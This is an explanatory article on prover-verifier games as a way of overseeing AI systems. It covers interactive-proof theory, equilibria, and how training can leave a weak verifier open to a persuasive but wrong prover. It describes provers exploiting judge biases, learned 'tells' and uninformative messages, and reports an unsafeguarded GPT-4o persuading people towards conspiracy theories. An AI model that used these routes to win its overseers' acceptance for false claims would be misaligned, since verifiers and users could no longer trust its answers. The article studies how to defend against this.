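# Misaligned incentives between provers and verifiers: when a training game rewards truth and when it rewards persuasion

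## Provers, verifiers and the difference between proof and persuasion

A prover-verifier game is a way of training or questioning AI systems in which a capable but untrusted model, the prover, argues for a claim, and a weaker but trusted model or person, the verifier, decides whether to accept it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework, taking the two roles from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much computation a problem needs. The game is meant to let a weak system get reliable answers from a strong one, but the prover is rewarded when the verifier accepts its claim, and it can sometimes win acceptance without being right.

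*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives an example in which a strong model, the prover, submits a program that should meet a specification written in ordinary English. A weaker model, the verifier, could not have written the program itself but must decide whether it meets the specification. The prover sends explanations and answers meant to win acceptance, while the verifier's objective is to output the true label, either "meets the specification" or "does not". Training the verifier towards that objective requires someone outside the game to know the true label. To get such labels, Hammond and Adam-Day took pairs of human-written solutions to coding problems, had a language model plant a subtle bug in one of each pair, and confirmed that the altered program failed at least one test. The median bug took seven single-character edits, so a general impression of quality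 would not expose it.

Many tasks have no true labels available, so developers often reward the prover according to a judge's verdict. A judge is a fixed model or person who, unlike a verifier, receives no training on true labels during the game, so its mistakes go uncorrected and the prover can find them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite earlier findings that language models acting as judges favour answers based on their position, their length or whether the judge wrote them, and warn that a prover could exploit this. *Trust but Verify* (2026) adds that a language model with frozen weights, working near the limit of its competence, may reject good arguments as well as miss flawed ones.

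### What an interactive proof guarantees

The standard for a trustworthy exchange of this kind is older than the AI systems. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, described a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that must finish in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. They contrasted proofs that can be "written down in a book" with proofs that can be "explained in class", where the listener may interrupt with questions. An exchange counts as an interactive proof if it has two properties:

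- Completeness: some prover can get every correct claim accepted. The verifier accepts a correct claim from that prover with probability at least 1 − ε_c.
- Soundness: no prover can get an incorrect claim accepted. Whatever the prover does, the verifier rejects an incorrect claim with probability at least 1 − ε_s.

The two small numbers are the completeness error and the soundness error. Hammond and Adam-Day require their sum to be below 1, because a verifier that ignores the prover and accepts every claim with probability p has a completeness error of 1 − p and a soundness error of p, which add up to 1. Completeness needs only one cooperative prover, but soundness must hold against every possible prover. The verifier therefore needs no information about the prover and, in the original definition, has to rely only on its own coin tosses.

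Those coin tosses are what let a weak verifier decide more than it could alone. The usual illustration concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one produces the other. Proving that two graphs are isomorphic is simple, since the prover can hand over the relabelling. Proving that they are not is harder, and Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, the journal version of the original paper, cite it among the early problems with an interactive proof but no known short written one. Goldreich (1994), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, sets out the protocol:

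1. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles its labels and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the graph it thinks the verifier started from.
3. The verifier accepts if the reply matches its secret choice.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy carries no information about the secret choice, so every prover, however powerful, is right half the time. One round has a soundness error of 1/2, and twenty rounds bring it below one in a million. The verifier never has to work out how the graphs differ.

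Interaction adds nothing without randomness. As Goldreich notes, a prover that could predict every question could write out the whole dialogue in advance and send it as a document. With randomness, interactive proofs can handle every question that a computer can settle using a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe this class is much larger than the class of questions with short written proofs. It includes claims that something does not exist, which Goldreich (2025), in a later article also called *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, singles out as the surprising part. This matters for code because one failing input is enough to prove that a program has a bug, but there is no equally obvious certificate that no input makes it fail.

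The classical theorems need a claim stated in mathematics, but a specification in English relies on human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) models that judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. The paper cites a proof that no single-prover system can cover every computation that consults an oracle, because if the result depends on each of many unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all. One response is to add a second prover who argues the other side. Chen, Kalai and Xi instead keep one prover and assume robustness, meaning that the result stays the same when up to a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A false result then requires many wrong answers, so random spot checks can catch it, and the most efficient version needs roughly 1/ε of them.

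Adding spot checks improves soundness but reduces completeness when the checker sometimes makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference organiser who checks a model's claim that a schedule contains no conflicts. If the schedule must satisfy 200 requirements and violates one, a single random check finds the violation with probability 1/200, regardless of how the model defends the schedule. If any bad schedule violated at least a tenth of the requirements, thirty independent checks would miss the problem at most about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). But if the organiser mistakes one satisfied requirement in a hundred for a conflict, a perfect schedule passes all thirty checks only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰).

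### Recall, precision and the choice of prover

Both properties have counterparts in the ordinary statistics of machine learning. Take 100 programs, 50 of them correct, and a verifier that produces these verdicts after hearing from one particular prover:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 45 | 5 |
| Incorrect programs | 15 | 35 |

Recall is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, here 45 of 60, or 75%. Anil and colleagues link completeness to recall and soundness to precision. Completeness requires that at least one prover can bring recall to 100%, while soundness requires that no prover can push precision below 100%.

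A table like this one describes a single prover, so it can show that a verifier is unsound but not that it is sound. If a more skilful prover also got 45 of the incorrect programs accepted, recall would stay at 90% but precision would drop to 50%. Precision also depends on the mix of programs. With the original error rates but only 10 correct programs in 100, the verifier would accept 9 correct programs and 27 incorrect ones, for a precision of 25%. The soundness error does not depend on the mix, so it is the better quantity to guarantee.

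Paradise (2026), in the lecture *Self-Proving Models*, draws a related contrast between trusting a model on average and trusting a single answer. The user of a model with 99% accuracy cannot tell whether a particular answer is among the 1% that are wrong. A sound verifier lets the user check each answer, because its guarantee holds for every input. It also gives a guarantee about the model as a whole. If the model convinces the verifier on 98% of inputs, and the verifier's soundness error is 1%, then at least 97% of the model's answers are correct, because the verifier rejects at most 2% of answers and accepts wrong ones on at most another 1% of inputs.

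### Proof and persuasion

An argument is a proof if its acceptance depends on the claim being true, and persuasion if the same effort would win acceptance for a false claim. The same message can be either, depending on how the verifier handles it. A printout of passing tests is a proof, at least of what the tests cover, to a verifier that reruns them, but it is persuasion to a verifier that only counts the pages. The writer Scott Alexander made a similar point about human argument when he called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon", which LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* describes as a weapon that is stronger in the hands of the side that is right.

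In one experiment on people, AI persuasion was a nearly symmetric weapon, working about as well on average for false claims as for true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against, with no significant difference in size. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, so arguing for a theory usually meant arguing for a falsehood. Truth did have some advantage in producing large shifts, as 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more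 when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

In a later study with the standard GPT-4o, Costello and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11 points. So limiting what the prover may say can make acceptance depend more on the truth. This is well short of soundness, because the limit worked only to the extent that the model followed the instruction, and soundness has to hold even if the prover ignores its instructions.

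### How an incentive becomes behaviour

Training turns an incentive into behaviour by repeated small adjustments. A reward is a score that training pushes up, and a loss is a score that it pushes down. Paradise describes a simple version for provers, which generates a batch of conversations with the verifier, keeps the ones that ended in acceptance, adjusts the model to make such conversations more likely, and repeats. Truth affects this process only through the verifier's decisions. If the verifier is sound, almost all the conversations kept contain proofs, but if a confident tone can win it over, training makes the prover sound more confident.

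In the game Anil and colleagues define, the verifier's loss is −log of the probability it assigns to the true label. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier assigns to the label the prover is defending, which in the code example is always "meets the specification". Suppose the verifier gives that label a probability of 0.9. If the program is correct, both players have a loss of about 0.11. If the program has a bug, the prover's loss is still 0.11 but the verifier's is 2.3. The prover's incentives therefore match the verifier's on correct programs but conflict with them on incorrect ones.

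The outcome depends on how the players adapt to each other. A best response is the strategy that gives a player its lowest loss, given the other's strategy. In a Nash equilibrium every player is already playing a best response, so none gains by changing its own strategy alone, but the outcome can still be bad. Suppose half of all programs are correct, and every correct program has a certificate the verifier could check. Suppose also that the prover sends only persuasive claims without certificates, and the verifier rejects everything unread. The prover gains nothing by adding certificates, because the verifier won't read them, and the verifier gains nothing by starting to read, since there are no certificates to find. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the verifier is right only half the time.

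In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits first, expecting the other's best response. In the example, the verifier can lead by committing to accept a program if and only if its certificate checks out. The prover's best response is then to supply certificates wherever they exist, and the verifier is always right. This is a verifier-leading equilibrium. Anil and colleagues distinguish eight orders of play, and the choice among them matters considerably. Neural networks do not literally commit to anything, but training can imitate commitment. Hammond and Adam-Day describe updating the prover quickly in an inner loop and the verifier slowly, so that the prover stays close to a best response while the verifier's updates take that response into account.

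High accuracy during training is weak evidence that the players have reached such an equilibrium. Anil and colleagues warn that the verifier may instead have learned to read the prover's "tell", a superficial feature of its messages that happens to correlate with the true label. For example, if the prover writes longer comments when the code has a bug, a verifier could score perfectly by rejecting long comments, without examining any code. Its record would look the same as that of a verifier that checks proofs. Their records would diverge once the prover had a reason to shorten its comments and the verifier could no longer adjust, because the verifier that relies on length would start accepting buggy code.

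Anil and colleagues propose testing a verifier by freezing it, then training the prover further, or optimising the prover's messages directly, to win acceptance. If the verifier's precision falls sharply, it was relying on a tell or had some other weakness. If precision holds, confidence in the verifier should rise, but only to the extent that the search was thorough, because false proofs that it would accept may exist but be hard to find.

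## Theory: who commits first, and when the question is revealed

Anil and colleagues proved their results for a simple version of the game, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier answers without being able to ask for clarification. Each question, such as whether a program meets its specification, has a true label of yes or no, and the prover always argues for yes. The prover's strategy is a rule that assigns a message to every question. The verifier's strategy is a rule that takes a question and a message and returns q, the verifier's probability that the answer is yes.

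In this notation, the prover's loss is always −log q, while the verifier's is −log q on true claims and −log(1 − q) on false ones (natural logarithms). The players therefore share a goal on true claims and have opposing goals on false ones. Anil and colleagues chose these incentives so that cooperation would improve recall and conflict would improve precision. Whether this happens depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies.

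### Eight orders of play

The prover can choose its strategy before the verifier, after it, or at the same time. The players can also learn the question, including its true label, at different points. A player that chooses its strategy after learning the question can fit it to that one question. A player that chooses beforehand is like a trained network, which has to use the same weights for every question.

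For each order, Anil and colleagues consider whether equilibrium is necessary for a complete and sound protocol, and whether it is sufficient. If it is necessary, every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, so players that find one have no reason to leave it. If it is sufficient, every equilibrium is complete and sound, so players that settle anywhere have found a good protocol. Their answers are as follows:

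| Order of events | Necessary? | Sufficient? | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, question | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, question, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both players at once, question | Yes | No | The verifier may ignore the prover |
| Prover, verifier, question | No | No | The prover sends nothing informative |
| Prover, question, verifier | No | No | The verifier already has the answer |
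| Question, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier already has the answer |
| Question, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier already has the answer |
| Question, both players at once | No | No | The verifier already has the answer |

In the last four rows, the verifier chooses its strategy after learning the question, so it can ignore the message and always return that question's true label. This rule, which Anil and colleagues call the "trivial verifier", gives zero loss and is an equilibrium, but it is useless for any other question. A training run would have the same flaw if it adjusted the verifier to one labelled program at a time and never required a single set of weights to handle them all.

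Their argument shows that equilibrium is not sufficient for a complete and sound protocol in these four orders, but the claim that it is not necessary looks doubtful. A complete and sound protocol also gives the verifier zero loss on every question, and the prover can't do better against it, so it appears to be an equilibrium. This changes little in practice, because reaching an equilibrium still wouldn't be evidence that the verifier checks anything.

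### Why a leading prover stays silent

Suppose the prover commits first, before either player knows the question. The verifier then works out how the prover's messages relate to the truth and interprets each one as accurately as it can. If half of all claims are true, a prover that always sends the same message leaves the verifier at q = 0.5, which costs the prover 0.693. Alternatively, the prover could use two equally common messages, one moving the verifier to 0.9 and the other moving it to 0.1. Its loss would then be 0.105 half the time and 2.303 the other half, or 1.204 on average. More informative messages cost it even more:

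| Verifier's q after each message | Prover's average loss | Verifier's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 (silence) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.714 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.308 | 0.056 |
| 1 and 0 (full disclosure) | Infinite | 0 |

The prover can't avoid this cost by being informative only when it has good news. If the verifier interprets messages correctly, its average q across all messages stays at 0.5, so if one message raises q, others must lower it. Because of the logarithm, the prover loses more from the falls than it gains from the rises. The prover therefore does best by revealing nothing, and the verifier can only guess. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the media tactic of polluting the flow of information until people can't tell what is true.

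This result is an instance of a general rule from economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) studied a sender who commits to a way of producing evidence before a rational receiver acts on it. They proved that the sender should disclose nothing if its payoff is concave in the receiver's belief, meaning that each further rise in belief is worth less than the one before, and everything if the payoff is convex. The prover's payoff, log q, is concave. If training instead rewarded the prover with q itself, its average reward would be 0.5 whatever it sent, so it would be indifferent to how much it disclosed. If the verifier gave a yes-or-no verdict at a threshold, partial disclosure could raise the prover's average reward, as Kamenica and Gentzkow show with a prosecutor who designs an investigation. The prover's silence therefore depends on the logarithmic loss as well as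 on the order of play.

In some other games, a prover can commit first without this problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) analyses a debate in which a prover, Alice, commits before her opponent, Bob. If Alice always answers correctly, she wins whatever Bob does, so she loses nothing by committing to honesty.

### When both players commit at once

In simultaneous play, each player takes the other's strategy as fixed. If both choose before learning the question, every complete and sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can do better by changing strategy. The verifier's loss is already zero, and the prover convinces the verifier of every true claim and has no message that would convince it of a false one.

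There are also bad equilibria, such as the earlier example in which the prover sends no certificates and the verifier reads none. Anil and colleagues call this the "coordination problem", because neither player can adopt a protocol alone. Under these losses, only the verifier would gain by leaving such an equilibrium, although the name implies that both players would. With balanced labels, the prover's loss is 0.693 when the verifier ignores it, but infinite on every false claim when the verifier is perfectly sound.

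Anil and colleagues prove that every verifier-leading equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. They therefore propose searching for a Nash equilibrium, which is computationally easier, and then checking whether it is also verifier-leading. Their tests on a frozen verifier approximate this check. Training the prover further corresponds to the order "verifier, prover, question", because the prover must find one strategy for all questions. Optimising each message separately corresponds to "verifier, question, prover".

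### The theorem for a leading verifier

If the verifier commits first and the question comes later, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The earlier certificate example shows why such protocols are equilibria. A verifier that commits to checking certificates makes no mistakes, so it can't do better. The prover can't do better either, since the verifier already accepts every correct program and no message would make it accept an incorrect one.

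For the converse, suppose the verifier commits to a flawed rule. If the rule is incomplete, then for some correct program no message guarantees acceptance, and the verifier incurs a loss on that program. If the rule is unsound, some message gives an incorrect program a chance of acceptance, and the prover will send such a message because it plays a best response. In both cases the verifier's average loss is above zero. With a complete and sound rule, the prover would have responded with valid certificates and the loss would have been zero. The verifier therefore had a better choice, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. This argument depends on the prover responding to the new rule, which is why it fails in simultaneous play.

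The theorem needs several assumptions:

- **A perfect checking rule exists.** Some rule must accept every true claim with the right message and reject every false claim whatever the message. It has to be deterministic and free of errors.
- **The verifier can represent the rule.** The rule must be among those the verifier can choose. If the verifier is too small to check certificates, no choice may bring its loss to zero and the argument doesn't start.
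- **The prover finds its best response.** It must be able to produce certificates for true claims and to find any message that would win a false one. Otherwise a verifier can have flaws that never cost it anything.
- **Every question counts.** The loss is an average over questions, so an error on a question that never comes up costs nothing. Each question must therefore have some chance of appearing, along with its true label.

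A perfect checking rule is a strong requirement. Hammond and Adam-Day point out that a proof system with no soundness error can handle only problems in NP, the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that is quick to check. Interactive proofs get much of their power from tolerating a small chance of error. Hammond and Adam-Day also give a counterexample in which the equivalence fails when the verifier's best available rule is imperfect.

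The argument also has a gap if the prover commits before seeing the question. A perfectly sound verifier gives every false claim a probability of zero, so the prover's average loss is infinite whatever it does. The prover then has no strict incentive to send certificates, even for true claims. This problem goes away if the verifier always gives "yes" at least a small probability, because the prover's losses are then finite and certificates reduce them.

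Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, avoid infinite losses by giving the prover a finite reward. The prover chooses its own answer to a problem and alternates between two roles. The helpful prover earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky prover earns one for incorrect solutions that do. The reward can take many forms, as long as a solution that fits the prover's role always earns more than one that doesn't, and fitting solutions earn more when the verifier scores them higher. Under these conditions, they again find that verifier-leading equilibria correspond to complete and sound protocols.

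Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, extend the result to a model that rewrites another model's solution in a checkable form. They show that the equilibria are exactly the protocols that are complete, sound and faithful, where faithful means the rewrite keeps the original answer. Faithfulness replaces the requirement that the answer be correct, so the theorem can cover a solver that is sometimes wrong.

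In their proof, the verifier must have zero loss in any equilibrium because a perfect classifier of solutions would have zero loss. If the verifier still gave some incorrect solution a positive score, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to that solution, so the game would not be in equilibrium. But the proof assumes that the verifier could classify every solution correctly. Anil and colleagues assume only that the verifier can check certificates, which is closer to the purpose of the game, since a verifier that could recognise every correct answer unaided would have little need for a prover.

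### Gradient descent on the Binary Erasure Channel

The theorem describes equilibria but does not establish whether training reaches them. Anil and colleagues studied this question in a model simple enough to solve by hand. The model is named after the binary erasure channel in information theory, which carries a single bit that either arrives intact or is lost, but is never flipped.

In the model, the question is a bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier must guess it from the prover's message alone. The prover can send either a token stating the bit's true value or a blank. It is rewarded when the verifier answers 1, whatever the bit is. The token "1" proves that the bit is 1, because the prover can't send it when the bit is 0.

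Let a be the probability that the prover sends "1" when the bit is 1, and b the probability that it sends "0" when the bit is 0. A verifier that has learned to interpret the messages gives the correct bit a probability close to 1 after a "1" or a "0". After a blank, it gives 1 a probability of about (1 − a)/(2 − a − b), the share of blanks sent when the bit is 1. Anil and colleagues add a smoothing term that keeps the verifier's probabilities away from exactly 0 and 1. With a smoothing strength of 0.05 and a = b = 0.5, the verifier gives 1 a probability of 0.955 after a "1", 0.045 after a "0" and 0.5 after a blank.

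In simultaneous play, the prover treats these probabilities as fixed. When the bit is 1, the token "1" is more convincing than a blank, so gradient descent raises a. When the bit is 0, a blank is more convincing than the token "0", so b falls. Both changes reduce the share of blanks that come from a bit of 1, so the verifier gives 1 a lower probability after a blank, which increases the advantage of sending "1". In the end the prover always sends "1" when it can, and the verifier gives 1 a probability of 0.045 after a blank. Apart from the smoothing, this protocol is complete and sound. Anil and colleagues prove that simultaneous gradient descent reaches it from any starting point where the prover has some chance of sending every permitted message.

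In this example, the prover's average loss rises from 1.13 to 1.57, although it could have had 0.693 by sending only blanks. Each step the prover takes reduces its loss against the verifier's current interpretation, but the verifier then updates that interpretation.

A leading prover takes the verifier's update into account. Up to a constant factor, this changes the derivative of its loss with respect to a from −log(1 + u) to u − log(1 + u), where u is a positive number that depends on a, b and the smoothing. The extra u appears because each certificate makes blanks more suspicious. Since log(1 + u) is smaller than u, the derivative changes from negative to positive. At a = b = 0.5, increasing a lowers the prover's average loss at a rate of 0.32 if the verifier's interpretation stays fixed, but raises it at a rate of 0.13 once the verifier's reaction is included. The derivative with respect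 to b stays positive, so gradient descent drives both a and b to zero, and the prover learns to send only blanks, which is the same flood-the-zone failure as before.

Relative learning speed is not enough to decide which player leads. The proof for simultaneous play assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover, so the verifier is always responding to the prover. But the prover does not act as the leader, because its updates ignore that response, and this leads to the good outcome.

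The model leaves out two difficult parts of the problem. The players have an unforgeable certificate from the start and only have to learn to use it, and the verifier has no question to examine. For verifier-leading play, Anil and colleagues show only local convergence, meaning that training reaches the equilibrium if it starts close enough. Their experiments used small networks on this task and on a simple visual search.

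### What remains unproved for real networks

For larger networks, the best general results are also local. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) presents a training method in which the follower learns quickly by ordinary gradient descent. The leader learns more slowly, and its gradient includes both the direct effect of changing its own strategy and the indirect effect through the follower's response. In the certificate example, a verifier that starts reading certificates gains nothing directly, because there are none to read. Its gain comes from the prover's response, which an ordinary gradient leaves out.

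Fiez and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the method converges to the neighbourhood of a stable Stackelberg equilibrium if it starts near one. Their guarantees are stronger for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, but a prover-verifier game is not zero-sum because both players gain on true claims.

A local equilibrium can also be a bad one. Suppose that in the erasure model the verifier gives 1 a probability of 0.3 after the token "1", 0.5 after a blank and 0.1 after "0". The prover then always sends blanks. Raising 0.3 to 0.31 has no effect, because a blank is still more convincing, so a leading verifier that tries only small changes has no reason to change its probabilities. The prover would respond only if the verifier gave 1 a higher probability after the token "1" than after a blank. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025)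 treats ruling out a bad local equilibrium as a separate step when arguing that training has succeeded. It requires evidence that a good equilibrium exists within the models' abilities, that training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that the local equilibrium is approximately a global one.

The leader's gradient is also hard to compute. Hammond and Adam-Day note that the exact update involves inverting a matrix of second derivatives of the prover's loss, which is impractical for a large prover, and that an approximation that needs less compute may not converge. Anil and colleagues therefore trained for Nash equilibria instead. Kirchner and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently, and alternate between training the verifier and the prover, hoping to reach an approximate local one.

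Some stronger results exist for neural networks in other games. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) proves that alternating gradient updates find an approximate Nash equilibrium with high probability when each player is a sufficiently wide two-layer network. The proof covers a class of zero-sum games that does not include the prover-verifier game. Even if it did, the players could reach an equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover.

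Training usually stops at an approximate equilibrium, but the 2021 theorem covers only exact ones. A verifier can have an average loss very close to zero and still be unsound. Suppose one question in 10,000 is a false claim for which the prover has found a message that raises q to 0.99. The verifier's loss on that question is 4.6, but this adds less than 0.0005 to its average. Training therefore puts little pressure on the verifier to correct the flaw, even though it accepts the false claim 99% of the time when the question comes up. If users or attackers can choose the questions, this one may come up far more often than in training.

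Hammond and Adam-Day address this by replacing the average loss with the loss on the worst question, and prove an equivalence for approximate equilibria of the resulting game. Training on the worst case is harder because it requires finding the questions on which the verifier does worst, and a finite set of labelled examples may not include them.

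## Theory: general conditions on what each player wants

The 2021 theorems concern one pair of losses and a single message. Hammond and Adam-Day ask more generally what objectives the players must have. Their generalised prover-verifier game allows any number of provers and verifiers, many rounds of messages, and channels that only some players can read. Play starts with a random question that everyone sees and ends when one verifier, the deciding verifier, outputs "accept" or "reject".

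### Four conditions

A game belongs to the framework if it meets four conditions:

1. **Accuracy.** The deciding verifier's loss ranks outcomes by how often it outputs the true label. A lower loss always means higher accuracy, and equal losses mean equal accuracy.
2. **Verifier weakness.** If the provers send only random messages, the verifiers' lowest achievable loss is far above the lowest loss possible in the game.
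3. **Prover knowledge.** If any one of the provers could issue the verdict itself, without hearing from anyone, it could bring the deciding verifier's loss down to that minimum.
4. **Conflict.** For at least one pair of outcomes, some verifier strictly prefers one and some prover likes the other at least as much.

Without the accuracy condition, an equilibrium may have nothing to do with truth. A verifier penalised only for rejecting correct programs would accept everything, and a prover that wants acceptance would have no reason to change its strategy. Without verifier weakness, the verifier can settle the question alone, so the prover's messages are redundant. Without prover knowledge, even a fully cooperative prover may have no answer to give, so a wrong verdict could come from ignorance as well as deceit. Without conflict, anything that lowers a verifier's loss also lowers every prover's.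 A prover could then state the label and the verifier could believe it, once the two had agreed on what each message means.

Kirchner and colleagues, like Kim and Lee, assume a perfect classifier in their theorems, which is in tension with the idea that the verifier is weak. A perfect classifier could solve a problem alone by checking each possible answer in turn and keeping the one it accepts. For school mathematics, where most answers are small whole numbers, that wouldn't take long.

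### What the conditions leave open

Taken literally, the accuracy condition excludes the 2021 game, because log loss does not rank strategies exactly by accuracy. Suppose one verifier always gives the true label a probability of 0.75, while another gives it 1.0 on half the questions and 0.55 on the rest. The second is right more often on average (77.5% of the time, against 75%), but it has a higher loss (0.299, against 0.288). A perfect verifier is still best by both measures, since only a perfect verifier has a loss of zero, and the 2021 theorem relies only on this.

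Prover knowledge is also weaker than it may look, because it only requires that the prover would give the right verdict if asked. A model could learn from many examples to recognise buggy code reliably and still have no argument that a weaker model could check. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore have to assume separately, in each of their positive theorems, that a valid proof system exists.

The conflict condition is so weak that almost any prover satisfies it. A prover that is indifferent to every outcome meets it, and so does one that shares the verifier's goals on every program except a single buggy one that it wants accepted. If that program comes up once in a million questions, the verifier could believe everything this prover says and be right 99.9999% of the time, but it would have no soundness against a different prover.

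The opposite extreme is a lone prover whose loss is the exact negative of the verifier's. This prover can always send random messages, so that the verifier does no better than it would alone. The verifier can do at least that well by ignoring the messages. In equilibrium, the verifier therefore gains nothing from the prover, whoever commits first. Such a game can meet all four conditions, so the conditions alone guarantee nothing about truth. To be useful, a prover must be rewarded for getting true claims accepted as well as false ones.

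### Where the single-message result breaks down

The 2021 theorem assumes a deterministic checking rule that never errs. Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 7 covers the case where the verifier may randomise and some soundness error remains. They call a proof system valid if its completeness and soundness errors sum to less than 1. The proposition states that a verifier-leading equilibrium of the single-message game is then neither necessary nor sufficient for validity, even where a valid system with no completeness error exists.

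Their example has four questions, numbered 0 to 3, of which the odd ones are true claims. The verifier looks only at the prover's message, also a number from 0 to 3. It accepts message 1 always, message 2 with probability 5/8, message 0 with probability 3/8 and message 3 never. Compare two strategies for the prover:

| Question | True label | Restrained prover sends | Chance of acceptance | Pressing prover sends | Chance of acceptance |
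|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | 3/8 | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 0 | 3/8 | 2 | 5/8 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The restrained prover and this verifier form a valid proof system. The verifier accepts every true claim, and no strategy available to the prover gets a false claim accepted more than 5/8 of the time. But the pair is not an equilibrium, because the prover can do better by pressing its case on question 2. If the four questions are equally likely, switching lowers its average loss from 0.490 to 0.363. A proof system needs a verifier that withstands every prover and one prover that wins the true claims, but it doesn't restrict how hard that prover argues for false ones. In an equilibrium, the prover must exploit any soundness error. The 2021 theorem avoids this mismatch because its verifier has no soundness error.

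The published argument for the other half, that an equilibrium may be invalid, contains a mistake. It relies on a supposed equilibrium in which the prover sends message 3 on question 3. But the prover would switch to message 1, which every rule available to the verifier accepts. The verifier's best commitment in this example is to accept messages 0 and 2 half the time each, which gives a valid system.

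A different example shows that the conclusion is still correct. Suppose 49% of programs contain one common bug, 49% contain another, 1% contain a rare bug and 1% are correct. The verifier can only choose at random among three routines. Without the prover's annotations, all three reject every program. With annotations, routine A misses the first common bug and routine B misses the second, but both are otherwise right. Routine C rejects everything except programs with the rare bug.

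| Program | Share | Accepted under an even mix of A and B | Accepted with C used 96% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First common bug | 49% | 50% | 2% |
| Second common bug | 49% | 50% | 2% |
| Rare bug | 1% | 0% | 96% |
| Correct | 1% | 100% | 4% |

The even mix is valid, with errors of 0 and 0.5, but its average log loss is 0.679. The verifier can reduce this loss to 0.084, the minimum, by using routine C 96% of the time. The prover's best response is to annotate every program, so this is the verifier-leading equilibrium. The two errors at this equilibrium add up to 1.92. The verifier accepts nearly all the programs with the rare bug and almost none of the correct ones, because both kinds are too rare to affect the average loss much.

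### A game scored on the worst question

Hammond and Adam-Day's repaired protocol, which they call nip (for "neural interactive proof"), changes two things. The prover and verifier alternate messages over several rounds, so the verifier can ask questions. And the losses depend on the worst case. Let E_true be the verifier's highest chance of error on any true claim, and E_false its highest chance of error on any false claim. Then:

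- the verifier's loss is E_true + E_false;
- the prover's loss is E_true − E_false.

As in the 2021 game, the players' interests align on true claims and conflict on false ones, but now a single badly judged question counts in full, however rare it is. In the example with three routines, the even mix has a loss of 0.5 and the mix that relies on routine C has a loss of 1.92, so the verifier prefers the even mix, which is the valid one. With several rounds and random questions, the protocol can also handle every problem that a classical interactive proof can, whereas a single-message protocol that allows no errors can handle only problems with short certificates.

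This loss violates the accuracy condition more severely than log loss does. A verifier that errs 40% of the time on every claim has a loss of 0.8. A verifier that always accepts one false claim but is right about every other claim has a loss of 1, even if that false claim comes up only once in a thousand questions, making the verifier right 99.9% of the time. The second verifier ranks higher under their definition but lower under their protocol. The protocol's ranking is appropriate for a guarantee against every prover.

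Theorem 8 states that a pair of strategies in this game is a valid interactive proof if and only if it is an approximate verifier-leading equilibrium. This holds mainly because a prover that plays its best response convinces the verifier of every true claim it can and argues for the false claim the verifier is most likely to accept. The verifier's loss then equals its completeness error plus its soundness error against all provers, so committing to a low loss is the same as committing to a good proof system.

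The theorem uses "approximate" equilibrium in a loose sense. A valid system only needs a total error below 1, while an exact equilibrium is an optimum, so the theorem matches the two by setting the prover's tolerance at 1 minus the smallest total error that any valid system achieves. If the best system has a total error of 0.1, the tolerance is 0.9. Even a verifier that accepts true claims 55% of the time and false ones 50% of the time is valid. Repetition can make this test reliable, but separating 55% from 50% with a 1% chance of error either way takes roughly 2,200 independent runs on the same question. The theorem therefore identifies the right target for training, but a system near an equilibrium in this sense can still have large errors.

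### From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on a finite sample. The sample may omit the worst question, or the average may barely reflect it. Proposition 9 gives a condition to rule out each problem. First, for every strategy, the worst error in a large enough sample must be close to the worst error overall. Second, the strategy with the lowest average error on the sample must also have a worst error there that is close to the lowest achievable.

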